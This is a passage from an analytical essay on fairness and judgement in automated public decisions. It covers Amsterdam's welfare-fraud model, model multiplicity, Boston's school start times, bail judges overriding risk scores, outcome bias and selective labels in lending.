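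| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, since flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, and they shouldn't be taken as error rates among welfare applicants in general.

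Even when the burden on both groups is equal by the city's measure, honest applicants in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If the city had equalised the measure at 14% for both groups, the model would still, with those base rates, have flagged about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

Before the pilot, the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more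 often than people of other nationalities.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. As a simplified example, suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases as worth investigating. The developers would count each of the 60 as 50/60 of a case and each of the 40 as 50/40, which brings both totals to 50. They would then weight the remaining non-Western cases up and the remaining Western cases down, so that the model no longer learned that non-Western applicants were more likely to need investigating.

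This worked on the old applications. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined, also grew substantially.

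### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than before, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' flags.

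The excess flags were likely due to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applications. It came from a model trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal between groups.

The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources disagree about the set-up. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the claim that the model did better must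 rest on a comparison with an earlier period.

The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. That is about 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many of each, that probability would be about 3%. Privacy law also kept the individual records confidential, so Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its tests, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

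Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager said the team could not "definitely" rule it out and wanted another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias.

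In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city to abandon the project, arguing that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed variables such as age but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, warned that correcting bias against migrants as a whole could still leave bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city would have had little chance of detecting such bias with only 1,600 applications.

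### Where fairness belongs

Many computer scientists treat fairness as a measurable property of a model. This was useful in Amsterdam, where measurements revealed a large gap between nationalities before the model had affected anyone, and the same method exposed a bias among caseworkers. Narayanan criticises this approach but accepts that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a traditional office. He also credits campaigners for fair algorithms with forcing some real improvements. For example, British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas.

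A useless model can pass a bias audit. Narayanan describes a video tool for assessing job applicants that gave the same person a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If bookshelves are equally common in every group, the audit won't detect this flaw. Employers also use such tools mainly on applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres. Comparing groups of applicants within one system can't reveal this disparity, because applicants for better-paid jobs never go through it.

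Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error. In his view, fairness belongs to the whole institution, including its staff, its appeals process and its reasons for using the model. His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores for defendants awaiting trial benefited white defendants more than Black ones, an effect that an audit of the scores alone would have missed. The scores were no more biased than the judges, but judges in mostly white rural counties responded to them by releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed their decisions less. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

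One objection is that a whole institution is much harder to test, so an agency could use this view as an excuse to stop measuring. Narayanan doesn't want that, and he treats statistical measures as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination but shouldn't become targets. But he goes too far when he calls the link between an algorithm's statistics and people's lives "nebulous" at best. A flag from Smart Check sent an application to the enforcement team, and an investigation is unpleasant even if it ends well. For a system like this, the false positive rate is fairly direct evidence of how the institution treats people.

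Another way to judge fairness is to look at consequences. Equalising the error rates of groups A and B by raising group B's false positive rate would put 120 more honest people under suspicion and help nobody in group A. Baumann likewise finds cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. Looking at consequences can also expose a problem that affects every group. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, equal error rates wouldn't make detention based on these tools' scores fair.

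But a good total can include unfair treatment of some people. If a city saved ten families from eviction by wrongly accusing one migrant family of fraud, the total might look excellent, but the accused family would still have a complaint. If only consequences matter, the tenant on $3,400 also has no reason to object to the lack of an explanation for her refusal if she wouldn't have used one. Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, so a city that waits for consequences has to let some harm happen first.

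Someone who judges fairness by the model itself may think Amsterdam's decision to stop was sensible, because the model hadn't passed a test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw it as a return to caseworkers who had biases of their own. Someone who judges fairness by consequences would need to know how many people each method wrongly investigates, and how badly those investigations affect them. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

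## Choosing among options that all pass

Suppose the rent fund has complete records, a sensible rule and no unfairness between groups. If 900 tenants qualify for its 500 grants, there are more than 10^266 ways to choose the recipients, and all of them pass every check.

The options that violate no constraint make up the feasible set. A constraint only sorts options into permitted and forbidden. If one permitted list of 500 tenants would keep twice as many families housed as another, the budget check still returns the same pass for both. To rank them, the city needs an objective, which is a quantity it wants to make as large or as small as possible. With F for the feasible set and U for the objective, the city's problem is

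maximise U(x) over all options x in F.

The city can discard dominated options before anyone agrees on an objective. An option is dominated if it is worse than some other option in at least one respect and better in none. For example, paying 450 tenants and leaving $100,000 in the bank is dominated by paying those 450 and another 50, unless the city has another use for the money.

### Two grants and four applicants

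In November the city has money for two more grants, and four tenants qualify.

| Applicant | Eviction risk without a grant | Eviction risk with a grant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| C | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| D | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

In practice these reductions are hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same tenant both with and without a grant. If the figures are right, the six possible pairs compare as follows:

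| Pair | Expected evictions prevented | Includes the tenant at highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 | yes |
| A and C | 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 | yes |
| A and D | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | yes |
| B and C | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 | no |
| B and D | 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 | no |
| C and D | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 | no |

All six pairs pass. If the city cares only about preventing evictions and helping the tenant at highest risk, the pair A and B dominates every other pair except B and C. But the tenants may disagree. D, for example, would prefer any pair that includes D, so if each tenant's own prospects count as a separate criterion, no pair dominates another.

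That leaves two pairs. A and B have the highest risks, while B and C would benefit most. Raji and colleagues write these two ways of targeting help as formulas. Let Y(0) be 1 if a tenant would be evicted without a grant and 0 if not, and let Y(1) be the same with a grant. For a bad outcome such as eviction, the rules are

pay if E[Y(0) | X] > t (targeting by risk),

pay if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t (targeting by benefit).

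B gets a grant under both rules, so they differ only on whether the other grant goes to A or C. The argument for C is that the fund exists to keep tenants in their homes, and $2,000 does this far more effectively for C. If the city faced the same choice 100 times, choosing B and C would prevent about 25 more evictions than choosing A and B.

The argument for A is that people have a duty to help the worst off, and A is in the most danger. Prioritarian philosophers hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the city should pay A if a one-point reduction in A's risk is worth more than 3.5 times (35/10) as much as a one-point reduction in C's. A stricter view, that the worst-off person always comes first, would favour A even if the grant reduced A's risk by only one point, which is hard to accept when it could reduce C's by 35.

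Eviction risk may also be a poor guide to who is worst off. A might be able to move in with relatives, while C has a disabled child and nowhere to go. So the duty to the worst off doesn't automatically support ranking people by a risk score.

Offering different help may avoid the dilemma. Perhaps a legal aid clinic could negotiate a repayment plan with A's landlord, and a grant combined with the plan would cut A's risk from 90% to 40%. Then A would have both the highest risk and the largest benefit, and paying A and B would prevent an expected 0.90 evictions. Raji and colleagues recommend looking for changes like this, because a service may do little for the people in most need. They also cite research in which expanding a programme did more good than improving its predictions.

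Organisations sometimes adopt an objective without discussing it. Many US communities rank homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which they adopted after the federal government required some formal way of setting priorities. The questionnaire assesses vulnerability, which Raji and colleagues interpret as the probability of becoming homeless again within two years without extra housing support. Under that interpretation, adopting the questionnaire also committed communities to helping the people at highest risk first.

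A constraint can have the same effect. If the city required every pair to prevent at least 0.6 evictions, only B and C would pass. The software would then seem to be only following the specification, although whoever set the figure at 0.6 had already ruled out A.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even with an agreed objective, the result may depend on which model estimates the risks. Several models can be about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently, which is called model multiplicity. The models may differ because their developers chose different variables, or only because training started from a different random number.

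For yes-or-no predictions, two models disagree about a case exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If they make e₁ and e₂ errors and share s of them, then

number of disagreements = e₁ + e₂ − 2s.

Suppose each model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 tenants, and 40 of these errors are the same. Both models are 90% accurate, but each makes 60 errors that the other doesn't, so they disagree about 120 tenants.

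Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how often models with similar accuracy disagree in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using data ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. A model 1% less accurate than the best one made different predictions for over 17% of the people. For 44%, the prediction depended on the choice of model within that margin. These were simple linear models on one dataset, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

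Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that when many models are equally accurate, developers may be able to choose one that treats groups more equally without losing accuracy. For example, 100 of the city's evicted tenants were born in the country and 100 abroad. One model identifies 80 of the first group and 60 of the second, while another identifies 70 of each. Both identify 140 evicted tenants, so they are equally accurate if they also raise the same number of false alarms.

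In US employment law, if a hiring method disadvantages a protected group, the employer has to show that the method serves a business need. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would also have met the need. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this kind of claim, but workers can still sue.

Finding a less discriminatory alternative is hard partly because a model can look fairer in testing by luck. Suppose the city trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups, and tests each on 100 evicted tenants per group. If the models' errors were unrelated, the smallest measured gap would be only about 6 points. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas warn about a related problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). They conclude that a purely numerical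 definition won't work without held-out data, and propose asking whether the search for alternatives was reasonable. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Gillis, Meursault and Ustun offer a more exact method for lending, which either finds a less discriminatory linear model or proves that none exists on the data.

Switching models also changes who gets help. In the example with 70 of each group, the city would find ten more tenants born abroad and ten fewer born in the country. A tenant who is no longer found might ask why the city switched when the old model was no less accurate.

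A tenant who lost a grant because of a random number can reasonably object that the decision was arbitrary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained many models on random resamples of the same data to study how often something like this happens (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2024). For some people, nearly all the models gave the same prediction, while for others they split almost evenly. The researchers suggest that software should decline to make a prediction for the second group.

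A lottery for the city's limited grants would also be arbitrary, but it would give every tenant a chance, and tenants would know that luck decided, whereas a fixed model keeps refusing the same people. The harm grows if other organisations use the model too. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary employer doesn't necessarily wrong an applicant, because she can apply elsewhere, but that an arbitrary model used by a whole industry could shut her out of it. The rent fund may be the only one in town, which would put its tenants closer to the second situation. The city could average many models so that the result depends less on one random number, and hold an open lottery among tenants whose scores are too close to separate.

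### Boston's school timetable

In 2017 Boston Public Schools worked with MIT researchers to redesign the start times of all its schools. A district that staggers start times can use the same bus for several schools in one morning, so changing the times can save a lot of money. But the number of possible timetables is enormous, and a timetable that suits teenagers may not suit younger children.

According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the new timetable would have saved $12 million a year. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. The timetable was feasible and better than the old one on all three measures.

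It also changed the start times of 85% of the schools, with a median change of one hour. Some children would have had to start at 7:15 a.m. instead of 9:30, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). A school that starts that early also finishes early, so a parent who works until five has to find childcare. The savings and the figures on early starts don't include this cost.

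The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, partly through 17 community meetings. But The Regulatory Review reports that the district hadn't effectively explained how the new times would affect students' days, and that families couldn't try out the model. Families saw the new times in December 2017, nine months before they were due to take effect. The protests were so strong that the district withdrew them later that month.

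The strength of the protests doesn't show that the old timetable was better. According to a Boston Globe report excerpted on The Living Library, schools in whiter, better-off areas were already more likely to have the start times parents liked most, between 8 and 9 a.m., so some families were defending an advantage. Withdrawing the plan also kept most high school students on early starts. Teenagers who would have slept longer under the new timetable had less reason to protest than parents who had just lost their childcare.

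The designers, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, made a similar argument in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), writing that districts without such tools resort to ad hoc methods, which can be expensive, inequitable and bad for students' health. Bertsimas later said of the parents, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," according to K-12 Dive. Fortune (2023) reports that his team also argued that an algorithm would let Boston's leaders follow "an objective standard agreed on by the community" instead of giving in to special interests. It also notes that Bertsimas co-founded AlphaRoute, a school-bus routing company, so he had a commercial interest in this kind of work.

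The designers are right that the old timetable also favoured some families over others, but their claim of agreement is weak. Boston's families may well have agreed that teenagers should sleep longer and buses should cost less, but the consultation didn't establish how much disruption they would accept in return. An opinion article shared by Quest Parents (2017) held school officials responsible, and its headline asked readers not to blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. That is a fair point, and it is also a reason to show people the consequences of an objective before asking them to approve it.

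Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on San Francisco's schools and left more of the choice to officials. According to the Darden School of Business, their algorithms searched over a septillion options and found thousands of "reasonable" timetables, which the researchers put into interactive tools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the district changed the times at all 133 schools in 2021. The new timetable saved more than $5 million a year in bus costs.

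In a survey described on a student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), families' average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, where 3 meant neutral. It was 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so the averages may not describe all families. A state law also required later high school starts in San Francisco but not in Boston, so the interactive tools may be only partly responsible for the result.

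### What a wise choice adds

Choosing well also requires weighing factors that the objective often leaves out, such as whether someone can undo the decision, what would be lost by waiting, and whether it might be better not to act at all.

Suppose the city's agent needs a figure for a tenant's file and can either ask her or email her landlord. Both actions pass the policy filter, and the landlord answers faster. But emailing him would reveal that she has asked for help, and that can't be undone. If the objective is only to complete files quickly, the agent will email him, whereas a wise caseworker would probably ask the tenant first.

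Waiting can be worth its cost if it brings new information. The legal aid clinic needs two weeks to find out whether it can negotiate A's repayment plan, and there is a 40% chance that it can. The city pays B now and considers holding the other grant. If the plan works, paying A prevents 0.50 expected evictions. If it doesn't, the city pays C, but the delay has reduced C's benefit from 0.35 to 0.30. The expected benefit of waiting is

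0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38,

which is slightly better than the 0.35 from paying C immediately. If the delay reduced C's benefit to 0.20, waiting would yield only 0.32, and the city should pay C now. Caution is therefore not always wise.

The classic argument for departing from a general rule is in Book V, chapter 10 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he writes, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The lawmaker deals with the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. Equity corrects the law where its generality makes it fail. The person applying it should decide as the lawmaker would have decided if present and aware of the case.

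Aristotle compares equity to the flexible lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bends to fit the shape of a stone. A caseworker would be using equity in this sense if she accepted a landlord's letter as proof of debt when a tenant had no written lease. The council asked for documents as evidence that the debt was real, and it probably hadn't thought of tenants like this one.

Equity doesn't permit the caseworker to follow her own values. If the council had discussed tenants without leases and deliberately excluded them, paying one would overrule the council instead of completing its rule. She may not know whether the council overlooked these tenants or excluded them deliberately, and she may misjudge what it wanted. Aristotle's argument shows why a rule needs exceptions, but the people who make them may still choose the wrong ones.

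### Whether human overrides help

US bail courts offer unusually good evidence about people who overrule software. Judges see a risk score and a recommendation, then decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, which came to 18% of all recommendations.

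A strict judge will usually have less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is bad at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm).

Here M is the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again. If a judge releases 80% of her defendants, those she released are compared with the 80% the algorithm scores lowest. A positive ΔM means the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate.

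ΔM averaged 2.4 percentage points. At the city's overall release rate of 83%, that would be about 20 extra cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants. The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, the same figures as in the abstract of the accepted journal version. They also estimated that nearly 70% of judges would have done better by making their overrides at random.

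These estimates depend on filling in missing outcomes, because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. The courts assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' cases to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. If they hadn't used this random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Several estimation methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, but each requires some assumption about defendants whom judges didn't release.

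The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

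The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10% and let only them override the software. Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct changed little. Giving judges discretion can also affect groups differently. In Kentucky, Albright found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants, even among those with identical risk scores.

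People may also fail to override software when they should. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The paper adds that staff may be afraid to depart from a recommendation in case it turns out to be right. A right to override can therefore lead some people to override wrongly while others never override at all.

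This is strong evidence against assuming that human judgement improves predictions, but much weaker evidence against equity. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could compare them on one measurable objective. They acknowledge that comparison is harder where decision-makers may pursue several aims, as in sentencing or college admissions. The judges also generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. An assessor who spends time with an older person in her home may learn much more. The bail results therefore don't settle whether Australia should keep its ban on overrides in aged care.

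The rent fund could let caseworkers override the software if they write down a relevant fact it lacked, such as Thursday's hearing. "She seemed reliable" wouldn't be enough. This rule would exclude some good hunches, but a second caseworker could check the stated fact, and if the same kind of fact kept coming up, the city could add it to the form.

### Attempts to measure artificial wisdom

Some researchers want to test whether AI systems can make such judgements. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) defines artificial wisdom as reliably regulating decisions in context, including knowing when to keep a decision and when to change it. The definition doesn't involve consciousness. The paper gives no automatic preference to waiting or reversible actions, which is sensible because delay could harm tenant C.

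In Piran's main example, a system advises on whether to publish a research file. The file contains personal records, so the system should first withhold it and suggest publishing totals instead. Once someone has checked the totals, it should allow their release. If the sponsor then demands the original file, the system should still refuse. If an audit finds that readers could reconstruct personal records from the totals, it should pause the release until a review confirms corrected totals.

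A system that always withheld everything would be right at three of the six stages, but would respond correctly to only one of the three important changes. Raters would score seven aspects of each answer, including how well it weighs benefit, harm, reversibility and delay. Two more measures cover whether the system adapts to important changes and whether it resists irrelevant pressure. The overall score is 100 times the lowest of the nine results, so a system that got 0.75 for considering consequences and higher on everything else would score 75. Using the lowest result prevents a system from offsetting reckless decisions with politeness.

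Piran acknowledges that the test has not been validated. Simulations suggested that 24 scenarios in each subject area would measure a single criterion precisely enough, but they treated as known some quantities that a real study would have to estimate. Another simulation examined whether wisdom scores could help predict good decisions beyond what a system's general ability predicts. In simulated data with a moderate effect built in, the analysis detected the effect 74% of the time with 12 families of AI models and 51% with eight. Piran warns that this simulation was simpler than the planned study.

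The only real ratings come from an earlier version of the test. A pool of seven doctors and two AI researchers completed 71 records of how six chatbot set-ups handled five medical scenarios. Long-term consequences got the lowest average rating, 2.70 out of 4. The ratings showed that the chatbots' ranking can change depending on how the same scores are combined, and they don't establish which chatbot was wisest or whether patients would have done better with its advice.

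Other work from 2026 that Piran cites is also at an early stage. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, argues that AI systems need to monitor and regulate their own thinking. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, proposes ways to test moral competence.

Even if Piran's test succeeded, it would only compare answers with a specification. A panel of six, including two representatives of the people affected, would propose in advance which actions are acceptable in each scenario, and a second team would look for mistakes. Most specifications are written less carefully, but the panel could still overlook something, as the rent fund's designers overlooked the court date. Piran therefore also plans to test whether the scores predict the quality of decisions in separate scenarios, using a scripted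 model of the decisions' consequences. Since nobody would act on the advice, that test wouldn't measure what happens to real people.

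## What outcomes can show about a decision

Suppose the city pays applicant B, whose grant cuts the risk of eviction from 60% to 20%, and B loses the home anyway. The decision was still good, because B stood to gain more than any of the other three applicants. A 20% risk means that one in five tenants like B will lose their home despite the grant. Conversely, a caseworker who approves $1,700 without opening the documents has decided badly, even if the debt turns out to be real and the tenant stays.

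The quality of a decision depends on what the decision-maker knew or could have found out at the time, while its result also depends on luck. Decision analysts consider this distinction basic, but most people find it hard to apply.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70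 points higher when the result was good. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice to gamble was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The choice to take the $200 was rated 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if he learned that it would have won, so even a result that never happened affected the ratings.

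In a further experiment, the researchers told 29 students that the physician didn't perform the operation and had no extra information. The bias remained even when they left out ratings from students who thought outcomes should count. It also affected predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

In the last experiment, with 111 students, the more sensible decision had the worse outcome. Each student imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back, and switched to the ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red cards. But the students responded more favorably when the classmate won. Of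 the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some evidence for this, but not in every kind of case, so it can't be the whole explanation.

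*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap is larger than in the original, but the two are hard to compare because the design changed. The study had no version without a result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

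Only 44 participants in the replication said that outcomes shouldn't count, whereas seven of the eight students asked in the original study's first experiment said so. Those 44 also showed the bias, but most of the others were apparently applying a standard they believed in. Calling this a bias assumes that they accepted the stated odds and were rating the decision rather than the result.

The entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the original study. Related evidence comes from people with more at stake. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change strategy after a loss even when it was narrow and gave them little information. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports that experienced pilots judged decisions in simulated flights more harshly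 when the outcome was bad.

If the city reviews automated decisions only in files that ended in eviction, it will find faults, but the same faults may be just as common in files that ended well. It could ask reviewers to judge a mix of both before telling them what happened to the tenants.

### The argument for judging by outcomes

None of this makes outcomes irrelevant. There is a good argument that they are the final test of a decision system:

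- Organisations make these decisions to achieve something for people, such as keeping tenants in their homes.
- Complete inputs, a sound rule and passed checks matter only because they help to achieve it.
- The recorded outcomes show what the decisions achieved.
- Outcomes are therefore the final test of the system.

The premise about purpose is easy to accept for the rent fund. The premise that everything else matters only as a means is false if people are owed something regardless of the results. The premise about recorded outcomes causes the most trouble in practice, because the records mix the effects of decisions with luck, omit what would have happened if the decisions had been different, and may cover only some of the people.

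Luck is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because it tends to average out over many cases. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence in a series of similar decisions. Drawing a card gives information about a deck only if the deck's contents aren't already known. They also accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew.

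The city is drawing from an unknown deck. Suppose it thinks its policy is equally likely to be good, in which case 20% of paid tenants lose their homes, or poor, in which case 40% do. After one eviction, the probability that the policy is poor rises from 50% to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%.

That is a reason to look more closely, but not to scrap the policy. If 38 of 100 paid tenants lose their homes, that result is

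(0.4 / 0.2)³⁸ × (0.6 / 0.8)⁶² ≈ 4,900

times as likely under the poor policy as under the good one, and there is little doubt left.

This calculation assumes that the tenants' outcomes are independent. If the town's largest employer closed in December and 30 of the 38 had worked there, the evidence against the policy is much weaker. The cases must also come from one policy. If the fund uses an agent and the city replaces the agent's language model in March, the January results are evidence about a system the city no longer uses.

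### What people are owed regardless of the average

A UK family that meets the conditions for Child Benefit is legally entitled to it. If researchers found that the money made no measurable difference to children in 5% of eligible families, HMRC would still have to pay those families. It could report the finding to ministers, and Parliament could change the law. The rent fund works differently. It has 900 qualifying tenants for 500 grants, so qualifying gives a tenant a claim to proper consideration but not to the money.

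Some duties, such as giving reasons for a refusal, concern how an organisation treats a person rather than what it pays. Mukundan and colleagues argue that success on average is not enough to justify a consequential judgement about an individual. They base this on the principles of dignity and autonomy in *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 privacy judgment by India's Supreme Court, but their extension of that judgment is not settled law.

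Entitlements may exist because they make people's lives better, which would give Parliament a reason to judge the law as a whole by its results. But this doesn't permit an official to apply the same outcome test to each payment. Families can plan around a benefit only if officials don't keep reconsidering whether it does them any good. To find out whether HMRC fulfils its duty to pay, an evaluator would count how many eligible families received the full amount on time.

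### The missing counterfactual

Suppose the city pays 100 tenants and 75 of them still have their homes six months later. The grants could have kept all 75 in their homes, or none of them. To find out, the city would need to know the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same tenants without a grant. Nobody can observe that outcome, a problem Raji and colleagues call the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

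Comparing the paid tenants with the unpaid ones doesn't solve the problem if the city chose whom to pay. Say it paid the tenants at highest risk. Of these, 25% lost their homes, compared with 10% of the unpaid tenants, so the grants seem to have made things worse. But suppose 55% of the paid tenants would have lost their homes without the money. The difference of 15 percentage points then has two parts:

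25 − 10 = (25 − 55) + (55 − 10) = −30 + 45.

Without the grants, 55% of the tenants who received them would have been evicted, 45 points more than the 10% rate among the other tenants. The grants reduced the recipients' rate by 30 points, to 25%. The city can observe the 25% and the 10%, but it has to estimate the 55%.

In the notation for outcomes with and without a grant, the average effect across all applicants is

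E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

A randomised trial can estimate this average without observing both outcomes for anyone, but it wouldn't show whether the grant saved a particular tenant's home.

### Selective labels in lending

The rent fund can look up whether the tenants it refused lost their homes, but a lender can't look up whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, because they never had a loan. The lender's records have selective labels, which means that outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision. Employers have the same problem because they see job performance only for the people they hired. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

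*Hidden Tails* (2026) includes 2012 records of 390,644 applications to LendingClub, a US online lending platform. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. If all of them had, the default rate among all applicants would have been 2%. If none had, it would have been 89%. The true figure is surely far from both extremes, but the records alone can't rule them out.

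Some of the gap is also harder to fill. LendingClub made no loans to people with a credit score below 660, who were 46% of the applicants, or to those without a usable score, so it has no similar borrowers to learn from.

Selective labels can mislead a lender even when it has lent to people of every recorded type. Suppose 100 applicants have irregular incomes. A loan officer phones their employers and approves the 20 with the best references, and 18 of them repay. The references aren't in the database, so a model trained on these loans would predict that 90% of people with irregular incomes repay. If only half of the other 80 would have repaid, the true rate is 58%. The model would look accurate on held-out loans, because the officer chose those borrowers too. The lender would discover the error only after replacing the officer with the model.

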